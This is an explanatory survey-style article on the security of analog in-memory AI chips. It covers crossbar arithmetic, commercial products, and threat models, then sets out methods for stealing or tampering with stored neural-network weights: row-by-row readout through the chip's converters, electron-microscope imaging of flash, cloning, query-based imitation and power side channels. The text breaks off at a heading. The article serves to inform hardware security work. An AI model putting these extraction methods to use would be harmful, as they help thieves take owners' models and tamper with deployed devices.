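# Tampering, Theft and Data Manipulation in Analog In-Memory Computing Hardware

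## How analog in-memory computing works and what there is to attack

Analog in-memory computing, often called compute-in-memory in the literature, runs neural networks on memory cells that also do the arithmetic. A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying those tables by incoming data. An ordinary processor fetches the weights from memory each time it uses them. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a cell, usually how easily current flows through it, and obtains the product by sending a signal through that cell.

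The main reason to build analog in-memory chips is to save energy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) note in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that moving weights between memory and processor can use more energy than the arithmetic. They cite system studies projecting that, for models small enough to fit on the chip, energy efficiency would be 40 to 140 times that of Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI in data centres.

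The same arrangement stores a trained model in the chip as a pattern of physical states. Because of how the cells compute, someone who has the chip may be able to copy that pattern, infer parts of it from the chip's power use, or change it while the device keeps working.

### A multiplication made of currents

The basic unit is the crossbar, a grid of memory cells with one cell wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. Inputs arrive on the rows as voltages, and results leave on the columns as currents. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, measured in siemens. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so each cell multiplies its weight by the input on its row. The cells in a column share one wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law their currents add up on it. The column's output is therefore a sum of products, the operation neural networks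 use most.

Four cells are enough to follow this with numbers (µS stands for microsiemens, µA for microamperes).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 0.2 V | 50 µS | 10 µS |
| Row 2, input 0.1 V | 20 µS | 80 µS |
| Current leaving the column | 12 µA | 10 µA |

Column 1 collects 0.2 × 50 = 10 µA from its upper cell and 0.1 × 20 = 2 µA from its lower one. Column 2 collects 2 µA and 8 µA. All four cells conduct at once, and a grid with hundreds of rows would in principle take the same single step, as Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson (2023), in *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*, explain. (A memristor is a resistor that remembers its last setting; RF means radio frequency.)

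The rest of the chip is digital, so the grid needs converters at its inputs and outputs. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage or a pulse, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column current back into a number. ADCs take up area and use energy, so designers keep their resolution low. Suppose the ADC in the example has 4 bits, which gives 16 levels, and covers 0 to 15 µA in steps of 1 µA. It outputs 12 and 10. A current of 18 µA would be clipped to 15, the top of the range. Widening the range to 30 µA would prevent this clipping but increase the steps to 2 µA. Many chips use a single range for a whole array, so widening it to fit a few large outputs makes all the other columns less precise.

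A conductance cannot be negative, but about half of a typical network's weights are. The usual solution is to store each weight as the difference between two cells in a pair of columns. If the two columns in the example form such a pair, they hold the weights 50 − 10 = 40 and 20 − 80 = −60, and the output is 12 − 10 = 2 µA, which matches 0.2 × 40 − 0.1 × 60. Other designs subtract one common offset from every cell. With an offset of 50 µS, the cell at 80 represents +30 and the cell at 10 represents −40. This uses fewer cells, but an error in the offset affects every column that shares it.

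Each cell can also hold only a limited number of distinguishable levels. When one cell is too coarse for a weight, designers split the weight across several cells, like the digits of a number. With 16-level cells, the value 50 is stored as 3 × 16 + 2. One cell holds the 3, its neighbour holds the 2, and digital logic multiplies the first column's result by 16 before adding the second. An error of one level changes the weight by 1 in the cell holding the 2, but by 16 in the cell holding the 3. An attacker who wants to damage a network with few alterations would therefore prefer to alter cells that hold the more significant digits.

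Real networks need far more than one grid, so the chip splits a large table of weights into tiles, one per array, and adds the partial results digitally. Some work stays off the arrays entirely. In Karfakis and Gupta's set-up, the first and last layers of every model are digital. So are the products inside attention, the step in which a language model weighs its inputs against one another, because both factors in those products change with every input. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, put the matrix work at about 95% of the problem in an interview with Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*. According to eeNews Europe's *Analog matrix processor opens up AI applications*, an earlier Mythic chip, the M1108, has 108 tiles, each with flash cells, ADCs, a small processor, a vector unit, some ordinary working memory and a network router. The chip also has a PCIe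 link to the host computer, and an attacker can target any of these parts.

### Cells that miss their mark

Setting a cell to an exact conductance is hard, so chips use a loop called write-verify. The circuit sends a programming pulse, reads the cell, compares the reading with the target and corrects the difference. A cell meant for 50 µS might land on 47, then on 51, and if the tolerance is 2 µS the loop stops there. Column 1 now gives 12.2 µA instead of 12. The ADC reads in 1 µA steps, so it doesn't register this error and wouldn't register a deliberate change of the same size.

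Write-verify also needs a precise ADC that can measure one cell at a time, so the chip contains a circuit that a thief could use to read the weights. Lillis and colleagues, drawing on work by Huang and others, warn that an adversary who observes the programming can extract the weights. In many arrays, a transistor beside each cell makes it easier to select that cell cleanly. Without it, current leaks through half-selected neighbours along so-called sneak paths and corrupts both reading and writing, as *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The transistors take up area, which doubles again where every weight needs a pair of cells.

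After programming the cells keep moving. In phase-change memory, conductance falls over time because the glassy part of the material slowly relaxes. The usual model is a power law,

$$g(t) = g_{prog}\,(t/t_c)^{-\nu},$$

where $g_{prog}$ is the conductance at the time $t_c$ just after programming and $\nu$ is a small exponent. With $\nu$ = 0.05 and $t_c$ = 25 seconds (illustrative values), one day takes away about a third. The 12 and 10 µA of the example become 8.0 and 6.7, which the ADC rounds to 8 and 7. A single digital correction factor of 1.5 then restores 12 but turns the other output into 10.5. Paired columns cancel drift only where both cells shift by the same amount. When both shrink by a third, as here, the difference between them shrinks by a third too, and for this reason Karfakis and Gupta apply a correction factor to phase-change arrays.

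Cells also have read noise, a random variation that differs from one measurement to the next. *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing* (2025) models it as Gaussian, with a spread that is proportional to the conductance and grows slowly with the time since programming. Averaging repeated measurements removes this noise but not programming error, because a cell programmed to 51 µS instead of its target keeps that error until the next write. The simulator behind *RACE-AIMC* (2026) gives each simulated chip one fixed noise pattern, on the grounds that real chips do not re-randomise between uses. A fixed pattern can also distinguish one chip from another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe, secure and trustworthy compute-in-memory accelerators*, treat this randomness as a resource for defenders, but also argue that such chips need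 security work before wide deployment.

According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), programming noise and converter noise outweigh the other sources of error. Karfakis and Gupta simulated resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs one day after programming. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, fell from 84.5% to 37.4%, and that of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. Rewriting each layer in an equivalent form that suits the array better, without retraining, restored accuracy to 82.9% and 72.2%. These results are simulated, though the kinds of error have been measured. They show that a sharp loss of accuracy is hard to diagnose, because it can come from tampering or equally from poor calibration and a day of drift.

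### What survives when the power goes off

For security, the most important property of a cell is whether it keeps its contents without power (non-volatile) or loses them (volatile). The drawbacks listed in the table for resistive, magnetic, phase-change and dynamic memory come from *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

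| Cell type | What holds the weight | Without power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Charge trapped in a transistor | Keeps it for years | Wears out with rewriting |
| RRAM (resistive) | A conducting path in an oxide, made and broken chemically | Keeps it | Programming error, stuck cells |
| PCM (phase-change) | The mix of crystalline and glassy material | Keeps it, with drift | Drift, costly writes, low endurance |
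| MRAM (magnetic) | The direction of magnetisation in a thin layer | Keeps it | Small gap between "on" and "off" |
| FeFET (ferroelectric) | Electric polarisation in a transistor | Keeps it | Wear and variation between cells |
| SRAM (static) | The state of a small switching circuit | Loses it | Large cells, so weights need reloading |
| DRAM (dynamic) | Charge on a tiny capacitor | Loses it | Constant refreshing |

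SRAM designs often use charge-domain computing, unlike the crossbar in the example, which computes with current. Each weight is stored as an ordinary digital bit, and the bit and the input together determine whether a small capacitor charges. The circuit then connects the capacitors in a column, and their shared voltage depends on how many were charged. If three of four equal capacitors were at 1 V and the fourth was at 0 V, the column settles at 0.75 V. The precision depends on the shape of the capacitors' metal plates, which manufacturers control well, and hardly at all on the state of a memory material.

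Volatile memory does not always lose its data as soon as the power goes. DRAM keeps its data for a while, and attackers have used that interval to move a memory module to another machine and read it, which is called a cold-boot attack. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks on mostly digital AI accelerators, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) report that researchers made on-chip SRAM in general-purpose processors keep its data through a shutdown by exploiting its separate power supply. They think the method could carry over to AI chips. Even so, an attacker has little time to recover weights from SRAM, whereas weights in flash can still be recovered months later.

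### Products in late 2026

Mythic sells the most developed non-volatile design. Its *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* describes chips that store the weights in flash memory and compute there. The company offers its M1 processor now and lists a successor, Vanguard M2, for 2027. According to Mythic's product page, the M1 holds up to 80 million weights and needs no external memory. For the next generation, Mythic has licensed Microchip's SuperFlash cells. Microchip (2026) specifies up to 8 bits per cell, ten years of retention at operating temperature, 100,000 write cycles and a read current of a few nanoamperes per cell. That current is roughly a thousand times less than in the four-cell example, whose values are closer to resistive or phase-change memory, so an outsider trying to measure a SuperFlash cell has much less signal.

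TetraMem, a Silicon Valley company, uses resistive memory. In May 2026 it announced that its MLX200, made in TSMC's 22-nanometre process, had passed initial tests in silicon, with evaluation kits planned for the second half of the year. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* lists the intended uses as voice and audio processing, wearables and always-on sensors. The newer MLX300 has only reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. It stores up to 64 million 4-bit weights, or 32 megabytes (Peddie 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*).

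These are small models by present standards. Phi-4 would need more than two hundred MLX300 chips. A thief could take a speech recogniser or an object detector from one chip, or possibly a very small language model. Such a model can be valuable to its owner, but it is far from a frontier system.

EnCharge AI, a company that grew out of research at Princeton, is often grouped with these two but uses a different kind of memory. Its EN100 accelerator computes with switched capacitors and carries 32 gigabytes of LPDDR, the type of DRAM found in laptops and phones, according to Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*. EnCharge AI's *In-Memory Computing (IMC)* confirms the use of charge-domain computing with metal capacitors. The best guide to the compute arrays is a paper on the company's website, *Fully Row/Column-Parallel In-memory Computing SRAM Macro employing Capacitor-based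 Mixed-signal Computation* (2022), which describes an SRAM array of 1,152 rows and 256 columns. The paper does not name the EN100, but it is fairly safe to infer that the product also uses SRAM. The available evidence suggests that all of the EN100's memory is volatile. EnCharge launched the EN100 in May 2025 and, as of November 2026, had not announced any shipments or published a price or benchmarks.

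Few of these chips are in circulation, so security researchers have had little chance to buy one and attack it. Lillis and colleagues noted in 2023 that much of the testing of memristor-based security circuits was still done in simulation because memristor devices were scarce. The situation has improved since then, but slowly.

### What an attacker might want, and who the attacker is

Lee and colleagues sort the dangers to AI hardware under the traditional headings of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. On an analog chip, confidentiality covers the weights, which may embody costly training and private data, and also the inputs users supply, such as medical readings or camera images. Integrity means that the results are the ones the model's owner intended. (Availability, the ability to use the device at all, matters too, but an attacker who merely wants a chip to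 stop working has easier means than anything particular to analog computing.)

Integrity is harder to check in this hardware than in digital logic. If somebody lowers the 80 µS cell to 60 µS, column 2 delivers 8 µA instead of 10 µA. Both are valid outputs, so no parity check fails. This is silent manipulation, a change that raises no error and leaves the device apparently in order. Lillis and colleagues cite a warning by Yellu and others that systems which tolerate inaccuracy need new measures to tell malicious errors from benign ones.

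Their survey distinguishes attackers by the access they have. A supply-chain attacker works between the first design files and the delivery of the chip, for example as a supplier of circuit blocks, a factory worker, a tester who watches the weights go in, or a distributor who keeps a few units. These attackers can copy the model, and some can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. A physical attacker has bought, stolen or captured the finished device. The survey cites the American drone that Iran reportedly captured by jamming its sensors and faking its satellite navigation signal. Mythic advertises its chips for drones, robots, cars and defence systems, so strangers will eventually hold some of them. A remote attacker can only send inputs and receive outputs.

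Security researchers classify an attacker's access as white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on how much the attacker can see, and treat this separately from the attacker's position. In the four-cell example, a white-box attacker can read the values 50, 20, 10 and 80. A black-box attacker knows that inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V produced outputs of 12 and 10 µA, and in a real network of many layers sees only the last layer's output. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as measuring the total current of 22 µA but not each column's share. Lillis and colleagues assign black-box access to remote attackers and at least grey-box access to anyone holding the device, while a supply-chain attacker may have any of the three.

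In practice, attackers can cross these boundaries. An attacker can open a captured device, learn the weights, and use them to craft misleading inputs for identical devices still in service. Attackers also don't always need physical access to measure power. Lee and colleagues describe remote measurements made through a software interface meant for power monitoring or through a sensor circuit placed beside the victim's on a shared programmable chip. Whether this works against an analog accelerator depends on what its host computer exposes, and a small embedded board with one user offers much less opportunity than a shared cloud server.

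### How this differs from a GPU

A conventional accelerator stores its weights in DRAM and loads them into the processor as needed. Lee and colleagues treat that DRAM and its connecting bus as the part of the system an attacker can reach without touching the processor. Someone who probes the bus can read or alter the weights in transit. Cold-boot attacks read the memory itself, and Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, can flip bits from software alone. Large data-centre GPUs are less exposed because their memory sits in the same package as the processor, and some security analyses count it as trusted. The contrast with analog chips is therefore greatest for cheap edge accelerators that have a separate memory chip on the board.

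A non-volatile analog chip such as the M1 or the MLX300 does not have this weight traffic. The model crosses an external connection only when someone loads or updates it, and then stays in the arrays. Even inside the chip, the weights do not appear as digital numbers during normal operation. WikiChip Fuse's *Mythic Rolls Out M1000-Series Analog AI Accelerators; Raises $70M Along The Way* explains that the cells operate on the weights without actually "reading" them. A bus probe that would capture a complete model from a conventional board captures only inputs and results from these chips during normal operation.

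An analog array must store its weights in a form it can compute with directly. A digital system can encrypt its memory and decrypt each block just before use, but a crossbar multiplies by whatever conductance is in the cell, so applying ordinary encryption to the conductances would give meaningless currents. Decrypting into the array for each use would not help much, because the cells would have to be rewritten every time. Flash cells rated for 100,000 write cycles would reach that limit in under an hour if they were rewritten for every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second. The simple approach is to write the model once and leave it there. The model then stays intact for years without power, even in a discarded device, whereas a GPU's memory empties within minutes at most.

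Although the EN100 does its arithmetic in analog, it belongs with the GPU in this comparison. Peddie estimates that a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, if it streams from the onboard memory, moves about 7 gigabytes for every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces. The whole model then crosses the card's memory connection several times a second, where anyone able to probe the connection can read it. The card loses the model when the power is off and has to reload it from the host's storage. TechRadar's *ReRAM is the replacement for (NAND) flash* describes the same pattern in chips without their own non-volatile memory, which load their data from an external flash chip into SRAM at start-up. An attacker who wants the data from one of those chips would target the flash chip.

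User inputs gain almost nothing from either arrangement. They reach the M1108 over its PCIe link and pass through DACs, working memory, routers and digital processors, much as in any other accelerator. Every column of every array also outputs partial results that depend on these inputs.

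## Reading the stored weights out of a chip

A thief who pulls an M1 or an MLX300 out of a drone also gets the model, which will run as soon as the chip has power again. In *Dependability of Future Edge-AI Processors*, Gomony, Gebregiorgis and colleagues (2023) count theft among the major drawbacks of memristor chips for edge devices and write that trained networks "may be easily stolen" from them unless the designer adds special countermeasures. How easy the theft is depends on the method.

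Tisha and Guin (2025), in *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories*, trace the general problem to a long-standing practice in computer design. Computers typically encrypt sensitive data in long-term storage and decrypt it only on its way into the SRAM and DRAM near the processor. Engineers saw little need to protect the data there because it disappeared when the power was turned off. That assumption fails for a non-volatile compute array, where the unprotected working copy is also the permanent one.

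Someone who steals a volatile chip still needs the copy of the weights that it reloads at start-up, which is kept in the host computer's storage or in a separate flash chip. In *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, a study of crash recorders in cars, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) note that a standard chip programmer can sometimes read a separate memory chip through a clip, without removing it from the board. Most memory chips come with full datasheets, and reading them takes only basic electronics and programming skills. The thief may still have to work out the layout of the resulting raw file. The owner can encrypt the stored copy, though, because nothing computes with it directly.

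An attacker may be able to read a volatile chip while it is still running. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) reports an experiment in which a laser scanned the SRAM of an MSP430 microcontroller in low-power mode. The scans distinguished single bits, and according to the paper, an attacker who worked out the memory layout could read the whole working memory. The chip needs power throughout, so a thief would have to keep the device running all the way to the laboratory.

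### Using the chip's own converters

In the four-cell example, an attacker can read the weights electrically by driving one row at a time and measuring the column currents. Driving row 1 alone at 0.2 V, with row 2 at zero, produces 10 and 2 µA. Dividing by 0.2 V gives 50 and 10 µS, the conductances of that row's two cells. Driving row 2 alone at 0.1 V produces 2 and 8 µA, which gives 20 and 80 µS. Two measurements recover the entire model, and an array of 128 rows needs 128. In *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) simulated a 40-nanometre resistive-memory design in which one array operation takes about 146 nanoseconds. At that speed, reading all 128 rows would take about 19 microseconds, so the obstacle is access to the array rather than time.

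Precision is a smaller obstacle. The 4-bit ADC in the example reads in steps of 1 µA, which at 0.2 V corresponds to 5 µS, so it can't distinguish a cell at 49 µS from one at 51 µS. The finer converter used for write-verify can detect smaller differences, and Huang and colleagues identify its output as the vulnerable point. Probing the cells directly would be difficult because they are packed so densely that the probe would probably damage neighbouring cells. It is far easier to read the ADC's digital output at the edge of the array.

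An attacker who can't switch on one row at a time can apply voltages to several rows at once and solve for the conductances. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V produce 12 µA on column 1, and inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 V produce 9 µA. These measurements give two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is 50 and 20 µS. An array with 128 rows needs at least 128 independent input patterns, and more in practice to average out the noise. This works only if the attacker can see the layer's raw column outputs, which normally stay inside the chip in a finished product.

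Attackers usually read out the weights through an interface built for a legitimate purpose. Every non-volatile chip has a path for loading weights, and Skorobogatov and Vertal describe two other kinds of access that manufacturers build in for fault-finding. Many chips have a factory test interface, on extra pins or sharing the ordinary ones, and many have test points on the silicon surface, under a protective layer, that lead close to the memory array. An outsider often has to reverse-engineer the whole chip before using either, which is slow and expensive, and the manufacturer may have locked the interface. An insider with the documentation skips most of that work, so the tester or the contract manufacturer is a more plausible thief by this route than a stranger who finds a crashed drone.

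Nobody appears to have published a readout of the stored weights from a commercial analog AI chip. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read every cell accurately, and they study what happens next.

### Looking at the cells directly

Physical inspection can read flash memory without using the chip's circuits. In *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM* (2016), Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods thinned chips from the back until the storage layer was exposed, then scanned them with an electron microscope, in which charged and uncharged cells differ in brightness. They distinguished 0s from 1s in an ordinary microcontroller and in a smart card, at about 4 kilobytes a minute. At that rate, reading the microcontroller's full 32 kilobytes would take about eight minutes. They estimated that the polishing machine cost about $6,000 and that renting the microscope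 cost under $100 an hour.

Researchers have since applied the idea to other chips and smaller cells. Skorobogatov (2017), in *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump*, used the microscope method on the flash memory of a medical device. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *Selective Staining on Non-Volatile Memory Cells for Data Retrieval*, used a chemical stain that marks charged and uncharged cells differently, and could distinguish them in memories made at 250 and 40 nanometres. *A Comprehensive Data Retrieval and Correction Approach From 40-nm Flash Memory*, a later paper by Zeng, Liu and Gan, adds a step that corrects errors in the recovered data.

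Skorobogatov and Vertal published the most complete result in August 2026. They recovered every bit from a 16-kilobyte memory chip in the airbag controller of a crashed van, even though an electrical surge had burned holes in the chip's package and destroyed its connections. The chip stores 6 error-correction bits for every 32 bits of data, and all of them matched the recovered data. They estimate that a suitable laboratory costs several hundred thousand euros, far above the 2016 figures, and say the work takes specialist training. The chip dates from the 130-nanometre generation, and they expect smaller cells and larger arrays to be harder to read but still feasible.

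The number of weights alone would not protect an analog chip. At the 2016 rate of 4 kilobytes a minute, or about 33,000 cells, reading the M1's 80 million weights would take about 41 hours if each occupied one cell, and twice that if each used a pair. The main difficulty is the number of levels in each cell, because all these researchers were sorting cells into only two groups. In the insulin pump study, software measured the brightness of every cell and looked for a gap between two peaks. A cell with 16 levels needs 15 such gaps, and a cell with 256 levels needs 255.

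Stored weights are especially hard to read from flash because the amounts of charge are tiny. According to Courbon and colleagues, a modern cell holds fewer than a thousand electrons. If an 8-bit analog cell spread a thousand electrons evenly over 256 levels, neighbouring levels would differ by about four electrons. The scanning beam also changes the charge it measures, and after a few dozen passes all the cells look alike, so an attacker can't just average more scans. Still, Courbon and colleagues' images showed more than two shades, probably because the cells held different amounts of charge. They suggest using these differences to diagnose ageing memory, but they don't convert brightness into a scale of levels.

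Resistive memory has no stored charge to image. Huynh, Cherian and Ahn (2021), in *Hardware Security of Emerging Non-Volatile Memory Devices under Imaging Attacks*, programmed RRAM and magnetic cells into their high- and low-resistance states and could not tell the two states apart under an electron microscope, because the metal layers on top hide the part that stores the data. An X-ray analysis that identifies chemical elements did distinguish the two RRAM states, because it detected oxygen only in the high-resistance cells, where the conducting path was broken. However, these test cells were 2 to 5 micrometres across, far larger than the cells in products.

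Tay, Cheah and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation on Data Retrieval in Emerging Non-Volatile Memory Devices*, came closer to a product. They exposed the cells of a 4-megabit RRAM from the front and retrieved data with a microscope whose fine conducting tip measures current. The method probes the same quantity an analog array computes with, so in principle it should extend to intermediate values, but the paper covers only high and low resistance. However, the memory manufacturer CrossBar announced in Design & Reuse's *ReRAM Proves Resistant To Invasive Attacks* that an outside laboratory, MicroNet Solutions, had failed to read its RRAM by electron-beam methods. This is consistent with Huynh and colleagues' finding that ordinary electron images don't show the state of an RRAM cell, but it doesn't settle whether a conducting tip would succeed.

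The case for reading weights out of phase-change and magnetic memory is mostly theoretical. Tisha and Guin suggest that an attacker who removed the layers above a phase-change cell could use a conducting tip to distinguish glassy from crystalline material, and that stripping or cutting through the layers of a magnetic cell could expose its storage layer. An electron microscope is poorly suited to reading phase-change weights because its beam disturbs the cells, and cells in intermediate states change erratically.

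Published work has recovered stored bits by physical inspection, but as far as is known, nobody has recovered multi-level analog values this way from flash, RRAM, PCM or MRAM. This gives some protection to chips that store several bits in a cell. It gives much less to designs that split each weight across single-bit cells, because a thief with a complete set of bits would have the exact weights. Huang and colleagues assumed such a design in 2020 because most industrial processes supported only single-bit cells.

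### What a clone loses on another chip

The simplest way for a thief to use the extracted conductances is to write them into another chip of the same type, which avoids training a model. This is the first of the two attacks that Huang and colleagues analyse. The copy may be inexact. A cell meant for 50 µS may actually be at 51 µS, and its copy may be at 53 µS. If the thief knows that the designer used levels 10 µS apart, rounding the readings to the nearest level removes the first error, and write-verify on the new chip limits the second.

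The converters are harder to copy. An ADC works by comparing a column's current with reference currents, and small manufacturing differences shift those references by an amount that is peculiar to each chip and stays the same over its life. The owner can correct for this by fine-tuning the weights on each chip after manufacture. Suppose the ADC on column 1 of the original chip reads 1 µA too low. Raising the upper cell from 50 to 55 µS brings the current to 13 µA, and the ADC outputs the correct 12. On a second chip whose ADC reads 1 µA too high, those tuned cells produce 14, whereas the original weights would have produced 13. Tuning for one chip has made the weights worse for the other. (A single cell can correct only one input exactly, so real tuning looks for the best compromise over many inputs.)

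Huang and colleagues simulated copying weights from one chip to others, using an eight-layer network that sorts small images into ten categories. The network reached about 92% accuracy in software and about 91% on a simulated chip after tuning for that chip's offsets. With the tuned weights copied perfectly onto other simulated chips, it scored between 40% and 70%, compared with 10% for guessing.

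Those figures probably overstate how well an ordinary chip would be protected, because the researchers chose circuits that would make clones fail. They compared two kinds of converter and picked the one that uses a single comparator for all levels, so its errors point in the same direction. In the other kind, each level has its own comparator, so random errors partly cancel. They also chose a comparator design known for larger offsets. A company that only wants accurate chips would try to shrink the offsets, which would make clones more accurate too.

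The owner's correction took one or two passes through 50,000 labelled images, and a thief with similar images and a fresh chip could presumably tune the stolen weights the same way. Huang and colleagues concede that a thief could also sell the weights as software, but expect little profit because the weights suit one chip's offsets. Their expectation holds only if the buyer doesn't retrain the weights. A network that scores 60% because of small, systematic shifts is a far better starting point for retraining than random weights.

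### Training a copy from inputs and outputs

The second attack needs only black-box access, so the package stays closed. The attacker runs the chip on many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new network to give the same answers. Huang and colleagues observe that few people can probe a chip, but anyone who has one can run it. The threat remains as long as the chip gives correct answers to whoever holds it.

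Reading the cells yields the owner's own weights and needs almost no computing, but it takes scarce equipment and skill. Imitation takes almost no equipment and replaces the owner's private training data, but the attacker must still pay for training, which Huang and colleagues describe as requiring clusters of GPUs and a long time. That description fits large models better than the ones these chips can hold. A small company can easily afford to train a network of at most 80 million weights.

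Collecting the examples is also easy. An online service can count a customer's queries, charge for them and cut off anyone who sends too many, but an attacker holding the chip faces none of these limits. A chip that processes 30 camera frames a second produces 108,000 input-output pairs in an hour, more than twice the 50,000 images in the training set of the simulated network. The attacker needs pictures of roughly the right kind, which a stolen drone's own camera can take. If the chip outputs only a final label, the attacker would need more queries, because a label reveals less than a score for every category.

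The copy is a new network with its own weights, so it won't match the original exactly and will differ most on unusual inputs. But it runs on any hardware, so chip-specific offsets, which make clones perform badly, stop only the first attack. Huang and colleagues recognise this and add a second defence, a secret reordering of the signals between layers. They did not train a copy, so they give no estimate of how many input-output pairs a good copy of an analog chip would take.

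### Why ordinary encryption does not fit

Encryption is the usual protection against theft of stored data, but here it has a more basic problem than wear from rewriting the cells. Even the simplest disguise, a secret number added to each weight, requires a correction that changes with the input. If the owner adds 20 µS to the upper cell of column 1 and 10 µS to the lower one, the chip holds 70 and 30 µS instead of 50 and 20. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V then give 17 µA instead of 12, an excess of 5. With the inputs swapped, the column gives 13 µA instead of 9, an excess of 4. To calculate the correction, the chip has to multiply the secret numbers by the inputs, which is as much work as the multiplication the array was built to do. It also needs somewhere safe to store as many secret numbers as there are weights.

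A real cipher doesn't allow even this kind of correction, so the chip would have to read the weights out one row at a time, decrypt them and multiply them digitally. Huang and colleagues note that this would be near-memory rather than in-memory computing. An array with 128 rows would need 128 reads instead of activating every row at once, and the chip would lose the energy saved by leaving the weights in place.

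Volatile arrays avoid part of this conflict. The owner can keep the stored weights encrypted and decrypt them once at start-up into SRAM cells, which tolerate constant rewriting and compute in place. However, the device must reload all the weights each time it wakes. Makers of battery-powered devices are drawn to non-volatile cells partly because they avoid this delay and use no power while idle, so the owners who would gain most from the encrypted reload are also the least willing to accept it.

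Encrypting the reload copy protects it from casual thieves, but a well-equipped laboratory may still be able to read it. Skorobogatov and Vertal maintain that they could have recovered the airbag data even if the manufacturer had scrambled or encrypted it, because flaws in a memory's controller can leak the contents and an attacker with fine probes can defeat the encryption inside the chip. Such an attack requires much more than a clip and a programmer.

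## What power consumption reveals, and circuits that reveal less

Someone who cannot reach a chip's memory interface, and has no electron microscope, can still measure how much power the chip uses. This can take as little as a small resistor in the supply line and an oscilloscope to record the voltage across it. Power use is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that carries information about the data. Security researchers have exploited it since the 1990s, when the usual target was the secret key in a smart card. In an analog chip, power and data are linked unusually directly, because the current that does the arithmetic comes from the power supply.

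### What the total current contains

In the four-cell example, driving row 1 alone at 0.2 V sends 10 µA into column 1 and 2 µA into column 2. Someone measuring at the supply sees only the total, 12 µA. Dividing by 0.2 V gives 60 µS, the sum of the row's two conductances. Row 2 alone at 0.1 V draws 10 µA, which gives 100 µS. More supply measurements can't separate the two conductances in each row, because for any pair of inputs the total is 60 µS times the first voltage plus 100 µS times the second. A chip with two 30 µS cells in row 1 and two 50 µS cells in row 2 would draw the same total for every input. In an array of 128 rows and 128 columns, the method yields 128 sums for 16,384 cells.

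Signed weights can make these sums more informative. Suppose the designer stores each weight in a pair of cells and always leaves one of them at the lowest setting, 10 µS. The pair of 50 and 10 µS in row 1 then stores a weight of size 40. An attacker who measures the total of 60 µS can subtract 10 µS for each cell to get 40, which reveals the weight's size but not its sign. In a row with many pairs, the same subtraction gives the combined size of all the weights attached to that input.

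Even that can be enough to do harm. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by Merkel and Su in which a crossbar's power profile showed how sensitive the network was to changes in its inputs. An attacker could use this to craft misleading inputs without knowing anything about the training data. In the four-cell example, the row sums are 60 and 100, so a small change to the second input will probably disturb the outputs more than the same change to the first.

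To recover individual cells, the attacker has to separate the columns, and one way to do this is through the ADCs. A chip usually has fewer ADCs than columns, so each ADC handles several columns in turn. Many designs use a successive-approximation ADC, which halves the range of possible values at each step by switching small capacitors, and the energy it uses depends on its result. An attacker who could follow each conversion might therefore obtain 10 and then 2, instead of only their sum, 12. *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, investigates this route for a resistive-memory accelerator whose weights are −1, 0 or +1. Each of the accelerator's ADCs contains an oscillator whose speed depends on the voltage being converted, so the amount of switching varies with the column's result.

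The wires offer another way. A column wire takes time to charge, and it charges faster when more current flows into it. Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, models the energy that column $j$ draws during a measurement of length $t$ roughly as

$$E_j \propto \left(1 - e^{-t\,G_j/C}\right)^2,$$

where $G_j$ is the total conductance of the column's active cells and $C$ is the capacitance of the wire. (The full version includes a small leakage term.) Because this is a curve and not a straight line, two columns with 50 and 10 µS no longer draw the same energy as two columns with 30 and 30. If $C/t$ is 50 µS, the energies come to 0.43 and 0.41 in the same arbitrary units, a difference of about 6%. That is small, but it lets the total depend on how the conductance is spread over the columns.

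Manufacturing variation makes such differences in current harder to detect. In *SCARE*, Sayyah Ensan, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) simulated resistive-memory circuits that perform logic operations instead of multiplication, and tried to infer each gate's number of inputs from the current. Small gates were easy to distinguish. As gates grew, each extra input changed the current by a smaller fraction, and the readings for seven-input and eight-input OR gates overlapped noticeably once the simulation included process variation. A crossbar with a hundred active rows would be much harder to read, but an attacker who can choose the inputs need not activate all the rows at once.

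### The layout of the network

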